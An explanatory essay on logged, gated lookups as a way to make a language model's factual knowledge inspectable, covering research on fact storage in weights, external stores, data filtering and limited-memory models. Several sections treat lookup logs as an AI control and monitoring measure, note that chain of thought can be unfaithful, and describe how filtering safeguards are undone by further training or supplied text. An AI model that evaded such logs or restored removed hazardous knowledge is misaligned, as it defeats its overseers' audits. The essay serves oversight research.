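# Permitted and logged lookups as a way to keep a language model's knowledge inspectable

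## Why a model's knowledge is hard to inspect, and what lookups change

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer program that produces text a small piece at a time by predicting what comes next. When someone asks for the capital of France, the model normally answers "Paris" without consulting anything. It computes the answer from billions of numbers fixed in training, and nobody can read the fact about France directly from those numbers. With permitted and logged lookups, the model instead requests facts from an outside source. Separate software checks each request against a list of allowed sources and records the request and what came back, so someone can later read the record to find out where an answer came from.

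It is harder to know how far to trust the record, because a model can make a lookup and still answer from memory.

### What training puts into the weights

Models work on *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. A model's *weights* (also called parameters) are the numbers that turn the tokens so far into a probability for each possible next token. In training, developers run the model over an enormous body of text, compare its probabilities with the token that actually followed, and shift the weights a little in the direction that would have made that token more probable. The quantity this procedure drives down is the *training loss*. For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ and weights $\theta$, it is

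$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

A token the model assigned a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one assigned 0.01 adds about 4.6.

The training loss does not separate grammar from facts. A sentence that ends in someone's date of birth produces a high loss until the model can reproduce the date, so training stores facts in the weights along with everything else. *Parametric knowledge* is what a model can state from its weights alone. In 2024, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, compared standard training to a closed-book exam in reciting arbitrary passages of the internet. He noted that models can even recite the SHA hashes of common numbers, which are long strings of effectively random characters.

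It is less clear how many times a model must be trained on a fact to retain it. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) write in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* that reliable memory takes many repetitions, while Karpathy says that a single update is sometimes enough for a lot of detail. Both may be right about different facts. This makes it hard to vouch for a model, because knowing that a document was in the training data does not show whether its contents are in the weights.

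### Finding, checking and deleting one fact

In an invented example, a benefits office runs an assistant on its website. Its model finished training last year, when the weekly rate of one allowance was 92.40, and it can reproduce that figure from its weights. This year's official table lists 96.10. An official who wants to correct the figure in the model itself would have to find where the weights store 92.40, make sure there is no other copy, and delete it.

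Finding a fact inside a model is already difficult. A model passes its input through a stack of *layers*, each transforming the output of the one before. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) tested which layers a model needs to complete sentences such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They picked a candidate chain of layers, supplied the layers in between with values computed from the same sentence about Bill Gates, and checked whether the model still answered "German". They used 2,000 prompts for each of two models with about eight billion weights. The average chain had about six layers in Llama 3.1 and eight in Qwen3, and many chains skipped layers. In 80.1% of cases for Llama and 82.7% for Qwen, they also found a second, longer and deeper chain that gave the same answer. They could not determine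 whether the models use these second chains in ordinary operation or whether the chains are leftovers of training. Either way, an official who blocked the first chain could not assume that the fact was gone.

In earlier work that seemed to offer a simpler approach, Dai and colleagues (2022) reported that they could identify "knowledge neurons", single units inside a layer that strongly affect whether a model produces a particular fact. *Darkness Visible* (2026) repeats the method on 20 prompts and finds largely the same neurons whether the answer is "Paris", "Jupiter" or "Au", which would be unexpected if each neuron stored its own fact. Switching off the top 20 neurons raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 8 percentage points. The paper's explanation is that these neurons route information, so they can influence an answer without storing it. Twenty prompts is a small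 test, and Dai and colleagues studied a different type of model, so their original result may still hold. Even so, a neuron's strong influence on an answer is poor evidence that the fact is stored there.

The results in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* are more encouraging for the official. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for single neurons tied to a person or place. In the model Qwen2.5-7B, they reversed the output of one neuron tied to Barack Obama. On a scale where 1 is normal, recall about Obama fell to 0.123, while recall about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of 200 popular entities, 131 had a neuron that behaved this way. But the effect was weaker in the other six models, and the entities tested were popular, unlike an obscure allowance. Such a neuron also controls access to the entity as a whole, so even if the allowance had one, silencing it might remove who qualifies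 and how to apply along with the outdated rate.

Asking a model questions to check what it knows can also mislead, because the model may produce a fact in one question format but not in another. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) tracked 230 simple facts through 105 saved stages in the training of the model OLMo-3-7B. It tested each fact in six formats, including an open question, a multiple-choice question and a statement to judge true or false. If the weights held one shared copy of a fact, a model that could produce it in one format should also produce it in any other format at which it was generally competent. In 47.9% of the 1,031 pairs of fact and format that could test this, the model did not produce the fact in that format by the expected stage. For a version with 32 billion weights, the figure was 50.3%.

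Elhelo and colleagues also found, in other models, that separate small sets of components are used to recall the same fact in different formats. For questions about countries' official languages, disabling the set for one format cut accuracy by 29% to 89% in that format and by at most 8% in the others. So an assistant that fails to give 92.40 when asked an open question might still pick it from a list.

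The same problems make knowledge hard to delete. Elhelo and colleagues warn that an edit aimed at one format may leave the others intact. When they disabled the components for one format but let the model reason in writing before answering, it largely recovered what it had lost. Zhao and colleagues attribute the general difficulty to entanglement, meaning that the same weights carry both facts and linguistic skill, so it is hard to change one without disturbing the other.

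### One lookup, step by step

A lookup instead takes the fact from an *external store*, a database or document collection outside the model that people can read and edit. At the benefits office, this is the official rate table. Suppose a claimant types a question about the current weekly rate.

1. The question enters the model's *context*, the running text from which the model predicts its next token.
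2. The model generates a request in place of an answer, something like `lookup(allowance, weekly rate)`, between markers that software can recognise.
3. The software pauses the model. A *gate* compares the request with the *permitted list*, which sets out the tools, sources and argument values that the model may use, and refuses everything else.
4. If the request passes, the software runs it against the table and gets 96.10. It writes the request, the gate's decision and the returned value to the *log*.
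5. The software adds the returned text to the context, and the model resumes, now predicting from a text that contains this year's rate.

In the second step the model only generates text. It has no direct access to the table, so the gate and the log can be kept outside the model, where nothing in the weights can alter them. When the rate changes again, an office clerk edits one cell, and anyone with access can read the cell to check it.

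The fifth step is the weak one because the returned figure is only a few more tokens in the context, and weights that favour 92.40 still influence every prediction. Karpathy described a similar problem in programming in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He had written his own routine for synchronising several graphics processors, and the coding models he tried kept pushing him towards the standard component he had deliberately left out. He blamed "too much memory" of how people usually do it. The second step can also fail to happen, in which case the model answers 92.40 straight away and the log has no entry for the question.

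Systems differ in how strictly they match a request to an entry. Zhao and colleagues' system returns the entry whose wording is closest to the request, if the similarity exceeds a threshold. The entry may concern something slightly different from what the model requested, so a log needs to record both the request and the entry. Their model is an early *limited memory language model*, which is pre-trained to fetch specific facts from a store instead of memorising them. A looser and very common arrangement is *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), which puts retrieved passages into the model's input before it answers and usually leaves the knowledge in its weights intact. Under RAG, the assistant would have one rate in its weights and the other in its context.

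### The case for a model that has to look things up

Much of the interest in models that remember less has been about efficiency. *A Technique of Pure Reason*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, predicts a move towards "pure reasoners", which would be weaker than current models on facts but relatively stronger at reasoning, and would use tools to find the facts they lack. The post assumes that most of a model's weights store facts, and those weights add to the cost of every query. A few weeks later Karpathy published a very similar idea under the name "cognitive core", and that name caught on.

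He told Patel that he wanted models to have less memory "so that they have to look things up". He guessed that a good core might need about a billion weights, compared with something like a trillion in the leading models of the time. He would still keep some basic curriculum in the model, because a model that looks up everything cannot think in its head. Goedecke, in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, doubts that reasoning can be separated very far from knowledge. People learn techniques of reasoning from concrete examples, and a model stripped of the examples may lose the techniques too. If either of them is right, the models that auditors inspect will always have some facts stored in their weights.

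*A Technique of Pure Reason* argues that lookups could give people a second way to inspect a model's thinking. The first is chain of thought, the written reasoning that many current models produce before they answer. Inspectors find it very useful but cannot rely on it as a faithful and complete account of how the model reached its answer. If a very capable model depended completely on outside software for its facts, those facts would have to arrive in a form that people can read. People could then see what the model was recalling and hence, according to the post, what it was thinking about. This evidence would be much harder to fake than written reasoning, because the model needs the information loaded to do the task at all. The post claims this benefit for AI control, which means limiting the harm that a possibly untrustworthy system can do, but not for alignment, which means giving the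 system the right aims.

The argument is a good one for omissions, because a model that lacks this year's rate cannot reliably quote it without a logged lookup. Additions are easier, since an unnecessary lookup takes almost no effort, and a series of requests about housing rules would not prove that those rules affected the answer. The word "completely" is a larger worry. The main obstacle, as the post says, is that nobody yet knows how to train a capable model without it also memorising a great deal. One commenter suggested supplying the needed knowledge alongside each passage during pre-training, so that the model need not store it in its weights, which is similar to what Zhao and colleagues tried.

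Lookups would lose much of their benefit if a pure reasoner put its factual questions to other language models that are less clever but know more, as the post suggests. The log would contain a readable answer, but nobody could read the store it came from, so the benefits office would again be unable to tell where 92.40 came from.

### Drexler's shared stores, and an objection

K. Eric Drexler (2021) proposed a similar division of labour in *Language for Intelligent Machines*. He argued that machines should write what they learn into large shared stores of knowledge, in a form more expressive than ordinary text, such as graphs whose parts carry *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent meanings. Systems built on such stores, he suggested, could complement or replace today's "opaque, error-prone" models. *Large Knowledge Models*, an essay he updated in July 2025, makes the practical case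 more plainly. Nobody can attach a source citation to a fact inside a model's weights, whereas an item in a store is a separate object that can carry its sources, and people can add, remove or update it without retraining anything.

Unlike the rate table, Drexler's store holds numbers instead of sentences, which can make its entries harder to inspect. He concedes that, in the worst plausible case, people could tell what an entry was about but understand little of its content, so a plain table is the better choice for a benefits office.

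In the online discussion of the 2021 proposal, one reader raised an objection called "conservation of computation". The reader argued that a learning system, left to itself, will represent the world in complicated ways that people struggle to follow. If designers force it to keep its knowledge in simple, readable pieces and it performs as impressively as before, the reader inferred, the complicated representation has moved into whatever part of the system the designers left unconstrained. On this view, the designers are working against the training process, which favours whatever works, and they are less likely to succeed as that process becomes more powerful. The reader still thought the proposal useful as a rough picture of a model's knowledge, though not as a source of detailed guarantees.

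Drexler answered that he did not understand the phrase, but he agreed that how computation and capacity are distributed shapes where knowledge ends up. He rejected the picture of a single agent with everything crammed into it. Designers can build a system from many specialised parts, each with enough capacity for its task but not vastly more. In such a system, opaque networks that drive well or converse fluently complement a large shared store rather than replace it.

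On this reply, part of the model stays opaque, and limited capacity is meant to keep most factual knowledge out of that part. Whether it does is an empirical question, but the objection is stronger for some kinds of knowledge than for others. A feel for which claimants have misread a form will end up in the weights however the store is designed. But general skill can't produce the figure 96.10, so a model that never memorised it has to get it from an outside source. A record of lookups is therefore most promising for specific, arbitrary facts, and much less so for judgement.

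### What an audit has to establish

Suppose that the assistant tells a claimant 96.10, and the log has a lookup in the rate table a moment earlier. To conclude that the answer came from the table, an auditor needs four conditions to hold:

1. The weights do not supply the fact.
2. Every lookup passes the gate.
3. The log is complete.
4. The answer depends on what the lookup returned.

The second and third conditions concern ordinary software. If the assistant has another internet connection that bypasses the gate, or if the logging program drops entries under heavy load, engineers can find the fault by the usual methods, without a theory of what happens inside the model.

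The first and fourth conditions apply to the model, and either can fail even when the log is in perfect order. Last year the table and the weights both gave a rate of 92.40, so the assistant could have looked up the rate, ignored the result and answered from memory, and the log would have been the same.

The first and fourth conditions are both needed, because either can hold without the other. A model with no memorised rate might still take the figure from the claimant's own message ("my neighbour gets 96.10") instead of the table. And an answer can use the table for the rate, then give an eligibility rule from the weights in the next sentence. The conditions therefore apply to each fact separately, and one logged lookup doesn't show that everything in a paragraph was looked up.

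An auditor can test both. In a *substitution test*, the auditor changes the table entry in a test copy, say to 97.35, and checks whether the answer changes with it. In a *closed-book test*, the auditor switches lookups off and asks for the rate. Given what Elhelo and colleagues found, one open-ended question is not enough for the closed-book test, and the auditor should also try a multiple-choice version and a statement to confirm or deny.

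## Deciding which knowledge to keep out of the model

Before running a closed-book test, somebody has to list the facts that the model should not know. At the benefits office, the list starts with the weekly rates. It is less clear whether it should also include the eligibility rules, or the general fact that an allowance is a sum of money.

### Reasons for moving a fact out

The rates belong on the list because they change and because a claimant may want to know where a figure came from. *KARLA* (Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2026) trains language models to query a *knowledge base*, a store of facts written as subject, relation and object. Software can then mark the words that came from the store, and a reader can check them against a specific entry.

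Other facts have to be removable. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people the right to have data about them corrected or erased, and copyright holders may object to the use of their work. *EngGPT2* (2026), the report on a model of that name, invites copyright holders to write in and promises to leave their data out of future versions, but the current version keeps whatever it learned. If the same text were in a store, the operators could delete it the same day. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers removed sensitive personal information from all of the pre-training text before training started, and also removed near-duplicate passages to reduce memorisation.

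Rarity is another reason, though it may not last. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found that models' recall of scholarly references rises along an S-shaped curve with model size and with how much the training data covers the topic. At the bottom of the curve, models produce correctly formatted references with invented contents. The curve accounts for about 60% of the variation among 16 models. Larger models improved mostly on the rarer topics. If allowances behave like references, an obscure one might be absent from this year's model but present in next year's larger one, so the office would have to repeat its closed-book test with every upgrade.

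Hazardous knowledge needs different treatment from a rate, which the office moves from the weights into a store so that everyone can access it. A developer who keeps details useful for biological weapons out of the weights gains little by putting them in a store that anyone can query. Those details have to stay out of both the weights and the store, or go into a store that only some users can reach.

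### Where specific facts end and general knowledge begins

Zhao and colleagues use a sentence about Napoleon's birth to distinguish common knowledge from specific knowledge. It is common knowledge that he had a mother, who gave birth to him at some time and place. The date, the town of Ajaccio and the name Letizia Bonaparte are specific. Zhao and colleagues stress that the two kinds differ in more than frequency. Knowing that people have mothers helps with every biography, while knowing Napoleon's date of birth helps with very little beyond text about him.

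A model needs some common knowledge to make a lookup at all. Crespin and colleagues observe that population is an obvious thing to ask about Paris, but that it is much harder to know what to ask about "9-hydroxyrisperidone". It helps to know that this is a drug. Their system therefore returns a short description with each value, in case the model has not seen the item before, so the store also supplies a little general knowledge. When the store has no entry, their model falls back on its weights. That is sensible for general knowledge, but at the benefits office the model would answer 92.40 from its weights whenever a clerk forgot to enter a new rate.

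The obvious test is to move specific facts out of the model and see whether its general ability suffers. Zhao and colleagues compared models trained with and without this separation on five tests of language understanding and found that they scored about the same. They call the comparison a sanity check, which is a fair description because their largest model had only 382 million weights and therefore little general ability to lose. They also describe the choice of which facts to move out as underexplored. In their own work, another language model chose the facts by marking them in the training text.

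There is some evidence that individual facts cannot be cleanly separated from general patterns. In *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025) trained small models on invented people and varied how often members of a family shared a birthplace, an address and an occupation. The more the families had in common, the fewer weights a model needed to recall the same number of facts. The models were evidently storing patterns about families instead of some of the separate facts. If so, leaving one person's birthplace out of the training text would not keep it out of the model, since the model could infer it from the relatives' birthplaces.

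The same thing could happen with a rate. Suppose the training text included last year's rate of 92.40 and an announcement that all allowances would rise by 4%. The new rate is then $92.40 \times 1.04 = 96.096$, which rounds to 96.10. A model could produce that figure without a lookup and without having seen it in training. A list of facts to keep out therefore also has to include the facts from which they can be worked out.

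### How many facts fit in the weights

Houliston and colleagues also prove a limit on memorisation. They treat a fact as a name, an attribute and a value, such as a person, "birthplace" and "Germany". The names form a set $\mathcal{N}$ and the attributes form a set $\mathcal{A}$, where attribute $a$ has $|\mathcal{V}_a|$ possible values. The model has $P$ weights, each stored in $b$ bits.

The proof is a matter of counting. There are at most $2^{bP}$ ways to set the weights, and each setting gives one fixed set of answers. If any value can go with any name, the number of possible databases is

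$$\Big(\prod_{a\in\mathcal{A}}|\mathcal{V}_a|\Big)^{|\mathcal{N}|}.$$

Two different databases need different answers to at least one question, so they can't share a setting. A type of model that can learn whichever database it is given must therefore have at least as many settings as there are databases. Taking logarithms to base 2 gives

$$P \;\ge\; \frac{|\mathcal{N}|}{b}\sum_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\log_2|\mathcal{V}_a|.$$

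With a fixed set of attributes, the number of weights has to grow in proportion to the number of facts. The invented people in their experiments have four attributes each:

| Attribute | Possible values | Bits needed |
|---|---|---|
| Birthplace | 7 | 2.81 |
| Birth date | 16,800 | 14.04 |
| Current address | 213 | 7.73 |
| Occupation | 100 | 6.64 |
| All four | about 2.5 billion combinations | 31.22 |

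So storing each person's four facts takes about 31.2 bits, or 7.8 bits per fact. A 16-bit weight could in principle hold about two facts, but trained models store much less. Houliston and colleagues cite experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li in which models held about 2 bits of knowledge per weight. At that rate, a fact takes about 3.9 weights, and 4,000 facts about 1,000 people take about 15,600 weights.

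By the same arithmetic, a model with eight billion weights has room for about two billion such facts. Beyond that, it has to look things up because it can't hold everything. A benefits office's table has only a few hundred rates, so lack of room won't keep it out of the weights.

### Any number of facts with a fixed number of weights

For lookups, the same paper proves the opposite kind of result. Houliston and colleagues construct, on paper, a model that can retrieve facts from a database of any size. It deals with questions in fixed wordings, such as "Where was Thierry de Sienne born?", and works as follows:

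1. It matches the opening words against the known types of question, which tells it that the attribute is birthplace.
2. It writes the fixed beginning of a request for a birthplace.
3. It copies the name from the question, token by token. The position of the question mark and the known length of the closing words tell it where the name stops.
4. It closes the request, receives the value, and copies the name and the value into an answer.

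The model needs at most eight layers. Its number of weights grows at most with the square of the number of attributes and does not depend on how many people or values the database contains. Because the model only copies the name, the name can be absent from its training data.

The proof assumes that each question has a single question mark, at the end, and that no question type's opening words contain another type's opening. If a claimant types "is it still ninety-something for my mum", the model in the proof has nothing to match and no name to copy. Working out which allowance she means takes general knowledge that stays in the weights, and the theorem does not account for how much of it is needed.

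*T1* (2025) has a parallel result for checking sums. An accurate model without a calculator has to memorise an amount of information that grows with the table of possible sums, but according to the theorem, a model with a calculator memorises none. I take this to mean that the model with a calculator doesn't need to memorise the sums, because nothing in the argument prevents it from memorising them anyway.

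### What small models learned in training

Houliston and colleagues then trained very small models from scratch, with two layers and between 2,000 and 600,000 weights. Some had to answer from their weights, while others wrote a lookup and received the value. For each size of database, the researchers found the smallest model that recalled at least 95% of the facts.

For models that answered from their weights, the results roughly followed a straight line:

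$$\text{weights needed} \approx 8.14 \times \text{facts} + 5171.$$

The slope is about twice the calculated 3.9, so each additional weight held a little under 1 bit. This does not contradict the theorem, which gives only a minimum. The theorem concerns whether a suitable setting of the weights exists, and training may not find one. The 2-bit figure also comes from other models, trained in other ways. The 95% threshold makes the gap slightly more puzzling, since the theorem assumes perfect recall. The line is also not exact, because for small databases the requirement grew more like a square root, which Houliston and colleagues do not explain.

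Up to about 1,000 facts, the models with lookups also needed more weights as the database grew. Beyond that, the number they needed stayed almost flat. Tests on databases of facts the models had never seen showed why. Models trained on fewer than about 1,000 facts did worse than a trivial program that gives the same answer to every question, because they had memorised their own database even though they had a lookup available. Models trained on more facts had learned the general procedure and could use it on new databases.

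High recall on the original database could not have revealed the difference. This matters to the benefits office because a model may memorize a table of only a few hundred rates. It would be safer to train the model on a much larger and more varied table, with invented entries if necessary, and then test it on rates it has never seen. The threshold of 1,000 comes from one set of tiny models and may well differ for a large one.

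### Adding facts to existing models

Most organisations start with a model that someone else trained. Houliston and colleagues further trained six such models, with between 135 million and 8 billion weights, on 500 to 50,000 invented facts. Each model learned either to memorise the facts or to look them up. They tracked general ability with HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible of four ways to continue a passage.

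Memorising facts lowered the models' scores, most of all in small models with many facts to learn. Even the larger models' scores fell beyond about 10,000 facts. Lookups left the scores almost unchanged. With 500 facts, every lookup model kept at least 98% of its original score. Once the database was large enough to prompt lookups, the models learned the format of a request in fewer than 20 training steps, however many facts there were. Lookups make answers slower, since the model has to write a request and wait. Training was also somewhat unstable, and the researchers sometimes had to stop it early so that the models didn't lose other abilities.

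HellaSwag is a single test, and the lookup models may have changed less partly because they trained for less time. Training that barely changes a model's abilities probably also leaves its old facts in place, which is a bigger problem for an auditor. A model that could recite 92.40 before it learned to use the rate table can probably still recite it afterwards.

### SILO: legally risky text in a removable store

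In *SILO Language Models*, Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to divide a model's knowledge by legal risk. They trained models with 1.3 billion weights only on public-domain or permissively licensed text. They put copyrighted and private text, such as news, novels and emails, in a separate store that the models used when producing text but not during training.

Their more successful method works at every token. The store holds each token of its text along with a numerical summary of the words before it. When the model is about to predict, software finds the stored passages that most resemble the current one and sees which tokens came next. It then mixes the two predictions in fixed proportions:

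$$p(y) = \lambda\, p_{\text{model}}(y) + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{store}}(y).$$

Min and colleagues measured the results by *perplexity*, which is $e$ raised to the power of the average loss. It can be read as the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. SILO averaged 19.0 without the store and 12.0 with it on eight kinds of text that its training had covered poorly or not at all. Pythia, a similar model trained mostly on legally risky text, scored 11.3, so the store closed about 90% of the gap. A simpler method, which put retrieved passages into the context, lowered perplexity only to 16.9.

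These conditions were favourable because each kind of text had its own store of similar text, so the store was always relevant. Replacing SILO's own predictions with Pythia's, while leaving the retrieval unchanged, improved the results considerably. Much of what SILO lacked was therefore a general ability to predict news or email text, which a store could not easily supply.

The researchers tested removal with the Harry Potter novels. For each of the seven books, they measured perplexity with the other six in the store and again with all of them taken out:

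| Set-up | Average perplexity on the seven books |
|---|---|
| SILO, no store | 17.4 |
| SILO, store without Harry Potter | 16.5 |
| SILO, store with the other six books | 12.9 |
| Pythia, no store | 10.1 |

Removing the books from the store eliminated four-fifths of the store's benefit, and the rest came from other books. Deleted text can no longer influence predictions through the store, but copies in the training text, such as a long quotation on a permissively licensed web page, could still influence them.

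Min and colleagues caution that the store may still require permission from copyright holders and does not stop the model from copying a passage word for word. Licences also vary by country, so a book that is free to use in the United States may be under copyright elsewhere.

SILO is better suited to deletion than to auditing lookups. The model makes no specific requests that a gate could refuse, and a full log would have entries for every token. Zhao and colleagues criticise this family of methods for looking things up constantly, regardless of what kind of knowledge is needed. *FlexOlmo* (2025) addresses the legal problem more broadly, arguing that organisations need to train models without pooling their data, to choose which sources to use for a particular user, and to remove data when the rights to it expire.

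### Deep Ignorance: hazardous text

Anyone who keeps hazardous knowledge out of a model has to expect others to try to put it back. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and train further. They filtered the pre-training text and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They used a public set of questions about related but less dangerous biology in place of real weapons knowledge.

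The filter first searched each document for terms from a list. The strictest version excluded any document with at least two listed terms, which removed 8.42% of the main training text. A milder version used a small classifier to check the flagged documents from the last phase of training and restored those classified as harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

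The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. Their general abilities did not noticeably decline. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. O'Brien and colleagues admit that this is not much training in absolute terms. They think good training text may be the harder thing to obtain, since the public dataset and questions they used had cost over $200,000 to make.

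The filtered models could still use the knowledge when somebody supplied it. The researchers had another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and asked for questions that would be hard for a layperson without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the context. A second safeguard, called circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal processing of the unwanted subject, and it made models fail even when the context contained the answer. But no model withstood further training combined with a supplied abstract.

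The benefits office should aim for this behaviour, because its model should read the rate from the table without already knowing it. For hazardous knowledge, it means that the safeguard also depends on which sources the model can read. A filtered model with unrestricted web search may recover much of what the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues note that the user could then have searched without the model, so the model may add little. They also see an advantage for companies that keep their weights private. These companies could give only trusted users access to a database of sensitive biology, provided that the gate enforces the distinction.

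Filtering does not work equally well for everything. When other researchers removed toxic text from the training data, their models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better on precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the training text, than on general tendencies, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly says that filtering seems more effective on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. It also warns of high costs and filtering errors.

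### Later work on filtering, and who decides

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, point out that text with both good and bad uses is hard to classify. They suggest a filtered model for the public and an unfiltered one for trusted users. They tested models with up to 1.8 billion weights. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that, in these tests, filtering reduced performance on the unwanted subject more in the larger models. This is encouraging, though leading models are far larger.

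*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) pre-trains a model on filtered text and adds steps that raise its loss on the unwanted subject, which was medicine in the paper's tests. The tests measured how much further training on medical papers a model needed to match an unfiltered one. At one billion weights, the DETER model needed over 20 times as much as a model that had only been filtered. The method can make the model worse at the text it is meant to keep, although this trade-off improved with model size.

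Another approach leaves the knowledge in the weights and controls access to it. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) trains a model to answer hazardous questions only when a special marker stands at the start of its reply, and to refuse otherwise. Only the operator's software can write the marker. This preserves the knowledge for legitimate work, but anyone who bypasses the marker has access to all of it. The approach also loses the benefit of a readable source, because a log could show when the software wrote the marker but not where the answer came from.

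All of these methods give somebody the power to decide what a model will not know. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) argues that the same filters can be used to suppress targeted information, and that tampering with public data can affect other developers' models without those developers knowing. An external store is no harder to censor, and an operator can do it faster. But anyone with access to the store can at least look for what is missing, which is rarely possible with filtered training text. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering for harmful content, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result.

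## Pre-training a model to look facts up

Deleting every passage that contains a fact the developer wants to keep out of the weights is rarely practical, because an encyclopaedia with no names, dates or places would have few sentences left. A limited memory language model (LMLM) instead trains on the full sentences, with a lookup placed before each specific fact, but is not trained to predict the value that the lookup returns. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The 2025 version of the paper called these models "large memory" language models.

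### Marking the facts in the training text

Zhao and colleagues store each fact as a *triple* of entity, relation and value, such as "Napoleon", "Birth Date" and "August 15, 1769". They chose this form because such facts are easy to extract and check but hard for a model to memorise. Nobody could mark them by hand in about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia, so language models did it in three stages:

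1. GPT-4o, a commercial model from OpenAI, marked the facts in about 2,000 passages. Its instructions were to place each lookup only after the text had mentioned both the entity and the relation. The lookup for Napoleon's birth date therefore comes after the words "Napoleon was born on".
2. A smaller model, the corrector, filtered out bad lookups. GPT-4o reads a whole passage at once, so it sometimes wrote a request that nobody could have predicted from the preceding words. The corrector gave such requests a high loss, and the researchers discarded the worst 10%.
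3. Another small model, the annotator, learned from the cleaned passages and marked the rest of the corpus.

The annotator's 54.6 million triples, about one for every 55 tokens of text, became the external store. According to the 2025 version, they cover 9.5 million entities and 8.5 million different relations. The number of relations is surprisingly high, since GPT-4o was instructed to use standard, reusable names. A table designed by people would have one column for dates of birth, but this store may well have the same relation under several names. Someone who corrected a person's "Birth Date" could then leave an old "Date of Birth" in place.

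### Which tokens count in training

After marking, the sentence "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769" becomes a longer sequence in which the date appears twice:

| Piece of the sequence | Origin | Counts in the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| "Napoleon was born on" | original sentence | yes |
| marker that opens a lookup | annotator | yes |
| "Napoleon" | annotator (entity) | yes |
| separator | annotator | yes |
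| "Birth Date" | annotator (relation) | yes |
| marker that calls the store | annotator | yes |
| "August 15, 1769" | returned value | no |
| marker that closes the lookup | software | no |
| "August 15, 1769." | original sentence | yes |

The loss is the usual one with a switch $m_t$ for each token:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before $x_t$. The switch is 0 for returned values and closing markers and 1 for everything else. Researchers call this *masking* the loss. The model still reads the masked tokens, but training does not adjust the weights to make them more probable. The closing marker needs no training because software inserts it.

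The date in the original sentence does count towards the loss, but by then the lookup has already put it in the context. If a model assigns equal probability to 16,800 birth dates, the number in Houliston and colleagues' experiments, the date adds $\ln 16{,}800 \approx 9.7$ to the loss without a lookup. The model can reduce this only by memorising the date. When the date is in the context and the model copies it with a probability of 0.99, it adds only about 0.01. Copying works for every fact in the corpus, so it is much easier to learn than millions of separate dates.

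Masking makes memorisation less useful but does not rule it out. The model may still learn a little from the second copy of the date. It also trains normally on any fact the annotator missed. An unmarked sentence elsewhere might say that Napoleon was 35 when he was crowned in December 1804, and a model could work out from this that he was born in 1768 or 1769.

To check the effect of masking, Zhao and colleagues trained models on facts about invented authors. The loss on the returned values fell quickly with ordinary training but stayed high with masking, so the models trained with masking had not learned to predict the values at that point in the text. This result is weaker evidence about what those models could recall elsewhere, because recall depended heavily on the question format in Elhelo and colleagues' tests.

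### Matching a request to an entry

The trained model writes the opening marker, an entity and a relation by itself, and software searches the store for the value. The search has to cope with different names for the same thing, so it is a fuzzy match. A small separate model turns the request and every stored triple into vectors, which are lists of numbers. Software compares the request $u$ with each triple $v$ by their *cosine similarity*,

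$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The closest triple supplies the value. If even that one scores below 0.6, the software returns the word "unknown". In the 2025 version, Zhao and colleagues say that they had not trained the models to deal with this reply. At the benefits office, an assistant that receives "unknown" ought to tell the claimant that it has no rate, and nothing in the method teaches it to.

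Fuzzy matching can also return the wrong entry. In an example from the same version, a model with 382 million weights was writing a biography of the footballer Ko Itakura. It requested the year in which he joined a club, received "Kawasaki Frontale", and wrote that he had joined Kawasaki Frontale in 2013. Later it requested the competition in which he made his debut, received "Uruguay", and wrote "2019 Copa América". The lookups supplied neither the year nor the competition. An auditor could catch both mismatches from a log that kept the requests.

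The researchers also tried a stricter method that limited the model's requests to entries in the store. This would be easier to audit, since a request could no longer return an entry for something else. But it lowered the model's accuracy score on biographies from 31.9% to 23.5%. Zhao and colleagues think their store was too small for this method and expect it to do better with larger ones. A benefits office has few allowances and can give each one a fixed name, so it may have less need of fuzzy matching than a model that writes about all of Wikipedia.

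### How much the lookups improved accuracy

Zhao and colleagues trained pairs of models of the same size on the same text, one with lookups and one without. They tested the models' factual accuracy in three ways. For FactScore, a model writes biographies, and the score is the percentage of individual claims that a trusted source supports. T-REx has 11,615 short statements to complete, and an answer counts as correct if it appears within the model's first five words. PopQA asks about obscure people and things.

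| Model | Weights | FactScore | T-REx | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, same training text | 382 million | 14.0 | 52.0 | 22.7 |
| LMLM | 382 million | 31.9 | 58.1 | 50.8 |
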